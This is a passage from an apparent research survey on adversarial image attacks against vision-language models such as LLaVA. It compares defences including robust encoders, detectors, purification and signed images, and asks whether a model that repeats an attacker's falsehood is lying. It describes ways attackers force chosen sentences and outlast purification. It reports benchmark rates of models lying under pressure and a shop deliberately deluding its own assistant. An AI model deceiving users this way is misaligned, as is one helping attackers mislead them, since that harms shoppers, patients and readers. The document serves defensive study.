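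Warning the model in its prompt did not protect it as well as a robust encoder. When the prompt warned that the picture might be adversarial, undefended LLaVA's score at 4/255 rose from 3.0 to 5.0. Adding a random sentence instead raised it to 5.3, so the content of the warning evidently made little difference.

Later work on brief fine-tuning has brought smaller gains. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports beating FARE at 8/255 by an average of 1.8 CIDEr points on captions and 1.4% on questions. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines robust encoders to balance their strengths. It also shows that protection can fade quickly when an attack is stronger than those used in training. FARE trained at 2/255 correctly classified 70.6% of unaltered pictures, 44.6% of pictures attacked at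 2/255 and 18.6% of those attacked at 4/255.

### Chosen sentences at larger budgets

Wang and colleagues repeated the six-sentence test with ten photographs per sentence, 5,000 steps and larger changes. In the table, the second-stage models are labelled with the budget used in that stage.

| Defence | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 0% | 0% | 26.7% |
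| FARE, 4/255 | 0% | 1.7% | 65.0% |
| Double Visual Defense, 4/255 | 0% | 0% | 20.0% |
| Double Visual Defense, 8/255 | 0% | 0% | 3.3% |

Malik and colleagues ran the attack for 10,000 steps with three target sentences. At 8/255, it broke FARE in 12% of cases and never broke their own largest encoder. The success of attacks on FARE therefore depends on the number of steps as well as on how much the picture may change.

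TeCoA's better result than FARE at 16/255 may be misleading. Wang and colleagues suspect that LLaVA with TeCoA tends to write captions that depend little on the picture, which would make it harder to produce a chosen sentence by altering the picture. A model that wrote the same caption for every photograph would resist every targeted attack but be useless. At 4/255, no attack succeeded against either method, but the captions after the failed attacks scored an average of 65.2 with TeCoA, 80.4 with FARE and 107.8 with the strongest version of Double Visual Defense.

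The second training stage matters most against strong attacks. With the new encoder alone, the attacker made LLaVA repeat an insulting refusal in nine of ten attempts at 16/255. After second-stage training at 8/255, all ten attempts failed.

### Detecting altered pictures

A service could instead leave the model unchanged and screen the pictures. The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses CLIP to score each picture's similarity to 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. It then looks for unusual patterns in the scores.

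It condenses them into 43 measurements, which fall into four main groups:

- how strongly the picture matches each of the seven categories, and how evenly the matches are spread
- whether phrases with similar meanings get similar scores
- how far the scores for the two strongest categories differ from those of clean pictures
- how much the features and scores change when the picture is slightly shifted, blurred or adjusted in contrast

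A small network, trained on clean and attacked pictures, turns the measurements into one suspicion score. The researchers evaluated it with ROC-AUC. If each clean picture is paired with each attacked one, this is the share of pairs in which the attacked picture gets the higher score. Guessing would give 50%. When the detector had trained on the same type of attack, its ROC-AUC was between 91% and nearly 100%. When it had trained only on PGD and was tested on four other attacks, its ROC-AUC was between 90% and nearly 100%.

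The detector performed worse when the attacker also optimised against it. Its average over three attacks was 79.3% on one collection of small photographs and 83.8% on another. Four older detectors that measure distances between features did worse, averaging 64.8% to 75.2%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far say their detector retains substantial discrimination under such attacks, which is fair, but at 79.3% it ranks about one pair in five the wrong way round.

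A simple alternative that uses only the model's confidence sometimes did better than the new detector. On the third collection, with one version of CLIP, it scored 99.5% against one type of attack, while the new detector scored 91.7%. On other collections the new detector usually scored much higher, so its main advantage is consistency.

If a large service refused every picture the detector flagged, false alarms would frustrate far more honest users than the detector protected. In one test, it caught 92.9% of PGD attacks at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of clean pictures. If 100 of every million uploaded pictures were adversarial, the detector would catch 93 of them at these rates and flag about 50,000 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 540 would be genuine.

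The researchers also tested only attacks that made CLIP choose a wrong category, not attacks on the captions or answers of a complete vision-language model. An attack that gives a picture of a bird the features of a real bus might also give it a normal pattern of scores for a bus. The detector would then depend mostly on how much the features change when the picture is blurred or shifted, which was the most useful addition to the category scores in the tests. Checking the blurred and shifted versions raised the processing time to about 30 milliseconds, five times that of the confidence test.

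### Cleaning pictures before the model reads them

Purification changes every incoming picture in the hope of destroying any attack it may contain. The service can compress the picture, blur it, add random noise, or have a generative model redraw it. Wang and colleagues note that earlier researchers tried random noise and JPEG compression as defences for vision-language models. In the jailbreak study mentioned earlier, compression or slight resizing removed most of the attack's effect on Qwen-VL.

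An attacker who expects purification can optimise the image's average effect over many randomly changed versions, so that the effect doesn't depend on exact pixel values. Zhang and colleagues, who made commercial assistants call real historical photographs fake, applied such random changes during optimisation. They report that their images survive common kinds of degradation, and that even a screenshot of one can mislead a reverse image search. A purification method tested only against attackers who didn't expect it may therefore offer little protection.

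Stronger cleaning removes real detail along with the attack. Blurring might hide a dosage on a medicine box, and a generative model might redraw the number incorrectly. Robust encoders could reduce the harm that heavy compression does to descriptions. In Malik and colleagues' degradation test, going from mild to severe JPEG compression lowered the caption score by 10.7% with ordinary CLIP but only 2.2% with their largest encoder. This result doesn't show whether combining compression with a robust encoder would stop an attacker who had prepared for both.

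Randomised smoothing is a related method with a mathematical guarantee. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, no change below a certain total size can reverse it. Zhang and colleagues object that changes people can't see are usually larger than the guaranteed size. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of 4/255 in all 338,688 values of a LLaVA picture has a total size of √338,688 × 4/255, or about 9.1. Even a change of 1/255 has a total size of about 2.3. The method also has to run the model many times per picture, and captions rarely match word for word, so it is unclear how to take a majority vote.

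### Signed pictures

Zhang and colleagues suggest that cryptographic checks could help establish whether a picture is authentic. The camera would hash each photograph and sign the hash with a secret key stored in its hardware. Anyone could then use the matching public key to confirm that the picture came from that camera and that nobody had changed a pixel since.

Cropping, resizing and compression all change pixels, so they break such a simple signature. Newer systems therefore aim to prove that a published picture results from permitted edits to a signed original. An adversarial change isn't a permitted edit, so the altered picture would fail the check. Zhang and colleagues call this a hypothetical solution, and it would need support from camera makers, editing software and platforms.

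Signing images would also help some users much more than others. A news agency could sign its photographs, and an assistant asked whether one was genuine could check the signature before interpreting the image. The cameras that recorded the moon landing or Kennedy's assassination did not sign their images, though an archive could sign its scans. In an online shop, the seller is both the legitimate source of the picture and the possible attacker, so a valid signature on an altered watch photograph would prove only that the seller had published it. Most pictures online are unsigned, so a missing signature would rarely be a good reason for suspicion.

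### Fuller answers and less authority

A service can also make errors easier for people to notice. Zhang and colleagues propose encouraging models to explain their reasoning, because a detailed answer may mention something the user can see is not in the picture. In their tests of an attack on a painkiller, Grok revealed the error by discussing an acne medicine, but not when the question asked for a single sentence. A platform could keep such errors visible by having the assistant always say what it identifies in the picture before giving a verdict, even when asked for a short answer.

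Someone who reads "This is a Rolex Submariner" under a picture of a plain watch has reason to doubt the recommendation that follows. This defence relies on people reading the model's explanation. It works less well when the false description fits most of the scene, and hardly at all for users who can't see the picture.

The researchers' more drastic proposal is to give automated verdicts less authority. Platforms such as X could limit how widely an assistant's answers spread, mark them as possibly manipulated, or send corrections to people who had seen a false answer. Warnings alone may not help much, since blind Twitter users who were told how likely a caption was to be wrong trusted poorly fitting captions only slightly less. Limiting the reach of answers doesn't depend on readers noticing a warning, but it would also slow the spread of correct ones.

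These measures work better for public fact-checking than for private questions. Others can correct a false claim about a news photograph after it appears, but if a model tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible, the correction may come after the user has eaten it.

### Will robustness stay unsolved?

Zhang and colleagues expect models to remain vulnerable for the foreseeable future, and the field's history supports that view. In 2017, two researchers evaded ten published detection methods. A year later, they and a colleague broke seven of the nine defences accepted at a major conference, and in 2020 researchers broke all thirteen defences they examined. These defences had seemed to work until researchers designed attacks specifically for them.

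Critics of adversarial training accept that it has withstood such attacks better than other methods. They object that it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on clean pictures, and protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. An encoder trained against small changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker warps the picture or covers part of it with a patch. They add that an attacker can get past a partial defence by trying repeatedly. If a defence stops 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who privately tests 14 different pictures has about an even chance of finding one that works.

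Results from 2025 weaken the first two objections. Double Visual Defense applied adversarial training at web scale, and LLaVA lost little accuracy on ordinary pictures when it used the resulting encoder. The results don't answer the third objection, because the attacks made the same kind of change to images as the training did.

Partial robustness can still make an attack take more work. At 16/255, replacing FARE with the strongest version of Double Visual Defense cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 3.3%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 30 on average instead of one or two, each with thousands of optimisation steps. That may not deter an attacker who can use any product photograph, but one who needs to alter a particular news picture has fewer variants to try.

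A robust encoder also forces the attacker to make larger changes, which people are more likely to notice. Wang and colleagues found that images computed against their defended models had more obvious flaws than those computed against ordinary CLIP. At 16/255, some seemed to contain parts of the target sentence. A sighted user might notice these flaws and distrust the image, but a blind user would have no such warning.

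## Is a model dishonest when it states an attacker's falsehood?

A model that describes an altered picture falsely is usually mistaken rather than lying, because its description reflects the output of its vision encoder. This is less clear when an attacker has optimised the picture to produce one particular sentence, since the model may still have information about the true scene. Whether the model is mistaken or lying affects what honesty training can achieve and what a user can infer from a good honesty score.

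### What counts as a lie

Philosophers have no universally accepted definition of lying. The most widely accepted one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person and intends that person to believe it.

A lie can turn out to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in a cemetery. He thinks he is sending them to the wrong place, but the comrade happens to be there. If lying means saying something you believe is false, the prisoner lied, and someone who sincerely repeats a false report about an enemy's weapons did not.

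Some philosophers think lying doesn't require an intention to deceive. They say that a witness who gives false testimony out of fear is lying even if he expects nobody to believe him. Others reply that a coerced witness isn't asserting anything, because asserting something involves vouching for it. On a stricter view, people lie whenever they assert something they don't believe, even if they don't think it false.

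### Honesty, truthfulness and accuracy

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate three properties of an AI system. If S is any statement, then a system is

- truthful if states(S) ⇒ true(S)
- honest if states(S) ⇒ believes(S)
- undeluded if believes(S) ⇒ true(S)

A system that is honest and not deluded is also truthful, so an attacker can make it state a falsehood only by making it dishonest or deluded.

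Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, argue that many supposed tests of honesty measure only accuracy, or whether a model's beliefs are correct. Their benchmark measures honesty and accuracy separately. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt puts the model in a situation that rewards a false statement. Other prompts ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and two more ask about it indirectly if the answer is yes or no.

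If the model's neutral answers agree, the benchmark treats them as the model's belief. The model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief, and it is inaccurate if the belief contradicts the facts. If the neutral answers disagree, the benchmark records "no belief" and does not count a lie.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models from early 2025 or before. Published lying rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The rates are out of date and the study didn't use altered images, but the correlations show that more accurate models can be less honest.

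### When the encoder delivers the wrong scene

Suppose a seller uses feature matching to give a photo of a cheap watch the features of a Rolex. The model calls the watch a Rolex, and it gives the same answer when someone asks neutrally about the brand. The model is honest and inaccurate in MASK's terms, and honest, deluded and untruthful in Evans and colleagues' terms. It has not lied under the traditional definition, because it doesn't believe its statement is false.

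Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, who deceived commercial assistants in this way, write that the model "never knowingly lies or violates policy". They argue that the attack exploits a model's honesty, since a model with no reputation for honesty would lend no authority to the attacker's claim. Sometimes the model's words aren't false. In the rumour of Elon Musk's death, for example, the model only names the man in the picture it receives.

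Their claim fits best if the attacker can replace the whole picture the model receives, as in their idealised attack. In real attacks, the altered picture often leaves some of the original scene in the features, and printed text may contradict the rest. Given such mixed evidence, a model might say "Rolex" without having anything that deserves to be called a belief. On the strictest view of lying, that unqualified answer would be a lie, though most people would probably call it careless.

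### When the attacker writes the sentence

Some of the sentences forced by output matching can't be lies, whatever the model believes. The traditional definition of lying requires a statement, and "Please reset your password", which Schlarmann and Hein made OpenFlamingo output, is a request. Their sentence about side effects after vaccination is at least a statement in form.

Calling the model's false sentence a lie would require showing that the model represented the scene correctly but wrote something else. Under the traditional definition, the model must also have intended the user to believe the sentence. The attacker's optimisation changes the probabilities of words, which doesn't require the model to acquire that intention. Philosophers who don't consider an intention to deceive necessary could still call the sentence a lie if the model asserted it and believed it was false.

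The model is only partly like a coerced witness. The witness understands the threat and decides to say something false because of it. The altered picture gives the model no reason to say anything about vaccination. It changes the numbers from which the model computes its next word, so the attack is closer to moving someone's hand to forge a signature than to threatening them until they sign.

It may be better to say that the model asserts nothing. Evans and colleagues suggest ascribing beliefs to an AI system according to how well those beliefs predict its behaviour when it acts competently. They say the beliefs don't have to explain random output that the system produces when it malfunctions on some inputs. A forced sentence isn't random, but the attacker chose its content, so it is poor evidence of what the model believes. This explanation suits the image that made LLaVA answer hundreds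 of unrelated requests with the same advertisement. It is less convincing when a model answers "cat" to a question about the main object in a photograph, because the answer fits the question and the model may have misidentified the object.

The user can't tell these cases apart. People normally assume an assistant vouches for its answers, so a falsehood forced by an attacker can mislead them as much as a sincere mistake.

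### What further questions can show

We can test whether the model has misread the picture by asking it something else about the same file. In Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar's experiments on Qwen3-VL, output matching often made the model name and confirm the target while it still reported the source. If the source is a dog and the target is a cat, these answers don't contradict each other, because a photograph can contain both animals. Reporting both therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model says "cat" while knowing it is false.

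The table shows four invented sets of answers about a photograph of a dog that an attacker has altered to make the model say "cat". Each question starts a new conversation. The last column applies MASK's reasoning to whether a cat is present.

| Main object? | Description | Is there a cat? | Is there a dog? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | A cat on steps | Yes | No | Honest but inaccurate |
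| Cat | A cat and a dog on steps | Yes | Yes | Honest but inaccurate |
| Cat | A dog on steps | Yes | Yes | No clear belief |
| Cat | A dog on steps | No | Yes | Statement contradicts belief |

Only the bottom row would be evidence of lying, and even there the model might just have failed on one question. At a budget of 4/255, Qwen3-VL confirmed the target for at least 68% of the output-matched pictures, counting both complete and partial replacements. So at most 32% could fit the bottom row, and these include pictures on which the attack failed altogether.

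The free descriptions are more suggestive. Output matching often failed to make the model describe the target as the main subject, although it had learned to produce the target's name for a similar question. On video, the attack also weakened as the model sampled more frames, mainly because the model kept reporting the source. The researchers suggest that each frame adds evidence of the source that the attack has to override. If so, the model still represents the true scene somewhere while it gives the false answer.

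Asking further questions is a limited test of whether the model misread the picture. Qwen3-VL always chose its most probable next token in these experiments, so repeating a question word for word, as MASK does, would produce the same answer, and evaluators would need to reword the question. An attacker can also optimise the image for several likely questions. This would make the false answers more consistent, but the consistency wouldn't show that the model had misread the picture.

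### What internal features and confidence can show

Researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal features and predicts whether a picture shows a dog or a cat. They could then run it on an altered photograph of a dog while the model writes "cat". If the probe detected only a cat, the model would probably have misread the photograph. If it detected only a dog, the error would have arisen later, between the image features and the words.

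*Corrupted but Correct* (2026) applies the logit lens to every layer of the vision encoder and the language model, using 200 COCO photographs attacked with projected gradient descent. The logit lens translates a model's intermediate features into the words they would favour if processing stopped there. In some cases the attack corrupted these features but did not change the answer. The study reports that the language model suppressed the corrupted signal for resistant images and amplified it for susceptible ones.

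So an attack can make a model's internal features wrong while its answer stays right, which is the opposite of a lie. The traditional definition of lying also requires another person to lie to, so the phrase "lie to themselves internally" in the study's subtitle doesn't fit it. The amplification suggests that the language model makes some of its encoder's mistakes worse rather than merely passing them on.

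Finding the word "dog" in a model's features doesn't show that the model uses that information. Researchers could test this by removing the dog information and checking whether later answers change. Probes trained on ordinary pictures may also misread the unusual features of altered ones, and an attacker who knows about a probe could try to fool it.

A model's confidence is weaker evidence. Under output matching, a high probability for the target sentence shows only that the attack worked. The confidence a model states when asked is slightly more independent evidence, but a model that has misread the picture may be sincerely confident. GPT-4.1, for example, reported high confidence in a false diagnosis of an altered chest X-ray. Low confidence would be more informative. If a model said "This is a cat" and, in a separate conversation, put the chance of a cat at 10%, it would have asserted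 something it apparently didn't believe.

### Does a model believe anything?

All these tests assume that a model has beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that an internal state can carry information about the world without being a belief. Beliefs are states whose correctness depends on whether they are true, so a successful probe would not settle whether the model has beliefs.

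*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) defends a looser use of the word "belief". It accepts that models may not have beliefs in the sense that people do, but points out that strict definitions would also exclude many beliefs people hold. It expects an entity with beliefs to respond to new information and show some logical consistency. A model deceived by feature matching can meet both requirements, as when MiniGPT-4 kept discussing an astronaut on a horse that wasn't in the picture. Models attacked by output matching often give inconsistent answers.

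Ren and colleagues leave the philosophical question open and treat consistent answers as beliefs. As a check, they asked GPT-4o follow-up questions that removed the pressure to lie. Its reports of whether it had lied agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of cases. The same check would be much less useful for altered pictures, because a model reviewing its answer would still have only the altered picture as evidence.

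If models have no beliefs, they never lie in the traditional sense, but they are also never honest in Evans and colleagues' sense unless they state nothing. The claim that a deceived model "never knowingly lies" would then be true of every model in every situation, so it would not distinguish these attacks from other causes of false answers.

### Who is responsible?

The attacker deceives the user on any of these accounts, since the attacker knows what the picture shows and wants the user to believe something else. Whether the attacker also lies depends on the method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that making a statement requires conventional signs such as words, so wearing a disguise isn't making a statement. Changing the features of a picture of a watch is closer to wearing a disguise. But in output matching, the attacker composes a false sentence and delivers it through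 the model, and the traditional definition of lying includes lies told through an intermediary that isn't a person.

A human translator who is given a forged letter and translates it accurately hasn't lied. She also hasn't lied if someone forges a translation and puts her name on it, but in that case she didn't make the statement at all. Readers trust the text in both cases because of her reputation.

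Evans and colleagues define lying by AI systems without referring to belief. They call a false statement a lie if it is strategically selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no effort to make it true. A model's false description of an altered image is selected for the attacker's benefit rather than its own, so it doesn't fit this definition well unless the attacker counts as the speaker.

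"Truthful AI" mainly proposes a standard against negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. Evaluators would consider what information the system had, what AI systems of the time could do and how careful systems should be on that subject. The system's reasons for making the statement would not matter, so a model could violate the standard without lying.

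One way to judge whether an AI system was negligent is to see how other systems respond in the same situation. This test is hard to apply to altered pictures, because a picture that fools every system makes each one look blameless, while a picture that fools GPT-4o but not Claude makes GPT-4o look negligent. Evans and colleagues foresee that systems in one field may share a fault, and suggest that evaluators build their own system for comparison.

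A robust encoder such as FARE would be an obvious choice for resisting altered pictures, but it also leads to more mistakes on ordinary ones. Its success on one altered picture therefore wouldn't prove that a developer was negligent to use a different encoder.

Evans and colleagues divide responsibility between the developer, the principal (the person or organisation the system acts for) and outside sources of misleading information. When an outside source causes the falsehood, they think the falsehood was probably not negligent and nobody should be penalised under the standard, unless the system had no good reason to rely on that source. A stranger's altered photograph seems to fit this case. But researchers have warned about adversarial images for more than a decade, so a developer has a weak excuse if its assistant declares a medicine safe based on a stranger's photograph, particularly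 if the assistant doesn't say which medicine it identified.

They also hold principals responsible for misleading information that they share with their own systems. This rule works for an attacker who posts a picture on X and then asks Grok about it. Taken literally, it would also make an honest shopper responsible for uploading a seller's altered photograph, so it would need to depend on whether the principal knew the information was misleading.

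A system may state a falsehood even though no part of it is dishonest. Evans and colleagues compare this to a company whose spokesperson sincerely says something that other employees know is false. People might say that the company lied even though she didn't. Similarly, a model's image features might still show a dog when its answer is "cat". Under a truthfulness standard, the company behind the system could be accountable if the whole system could clearly have avoided the falsehood, whichever part failed.

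### What follows for honesty training

Training a model to say what it believes does not correct errors in what it perceives. Ren and colleagues tried two ways to make Llama-2 models more honest. An instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions by 12.2% and 8.8%, and adjusting the models' internal representations raised them by 6.6% and 13.1%. Neither method would help a model that mistakes a cheap watch for a Rolex. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues therefore call defences based on alignment training irrelevant to their attacks.

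Honesty training might make a forced sentence less likely before the attack begins. But an attacker with the weights could use gradients computed through the trained model to push the probability back up. Experiments that attack the same model before and after the training could test whether it makes the attack noticeably harder.

Honesty could help more once the user asks questions. Evans and colleagues doubt that developers can prevent every negligent falsehood, because deep learning systems are likely to behave erratically on some inputs. They suggest a weaker requirement that might hold even in the worst case, that a system never lie to defend an earlier mistake. It should give its best answer to each follow-up question and revise its earlier answer when the evidence contradicts it. If an altered picture still contains traces of the source, such a model might mention them and expose the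 error.

They call this kind of questioning truthfulness amplification. It can catch mistakes only if the system's errors on different questions are at least partly independent. Good feature matching removes much of that independence, because every answer depends on the same false features.

To train for truthfulness, a developer instead rewards correct descriptions of altered pictures, whatever the model would otherwise have believed. Double Visual Defense does roughly this in its second stage, which trains LLaVA to produce the right words from attacked images.

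Evans and colleagues also warn that a developer could get around a standard based only on honesty by giving a system false beliefs and letting it report them sincerely. They call this strategic delusion. An online shop could do this to its own assistant by altering the shop's product photographs, and the assistant would then mislead customers while passing a test of honesty.

### What follows for honesty benchmarks

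Ren and colleagues exclude prompts that might change a model's beliefs, such as claims that "new evidence suggests" something. An altered picture is also new evidence, so a benchmark that includes such pictures would have to establish what the model believes when shown the altered version. If the evaluators used the original photograph instead, they would mistake many sincere errors for lies.

Evaluators would be mistaken to assume that the model knew what the picture showed. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes a category of MASK examples that state the relevant facts in the prompt, so evaluators don't ask the model what it believes. That is reasonable for facts written in plain text, but a person looking at a photograph in the prompt can't assume that the model received the same facts from it.

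A model could also get a high honesty score despite a successful attack. Suppose a model describes 100 altered pictures. It gives false but consistent answers for 60, answers that conflict so much that it has no clear belief for 30, and consistently correct answers for ten. MASK's honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so the model would score 100% for honesty although it had an accurate belief about only ten pictures. Ren and colleagues report accuracy and missing beliefs separately, and a user of such a benchmark would need both figures as well as the honesty score.

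Testing on ordinary pictures would rarely reveal the problem. If 100 of every million uploaded pictures were adversarial, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance of containing one. Evans and colleagues recommend supplementing average scores with a search for the inputs that produce the worst falsehoods. For a vision-language model, that search would have to include attacks on the image.
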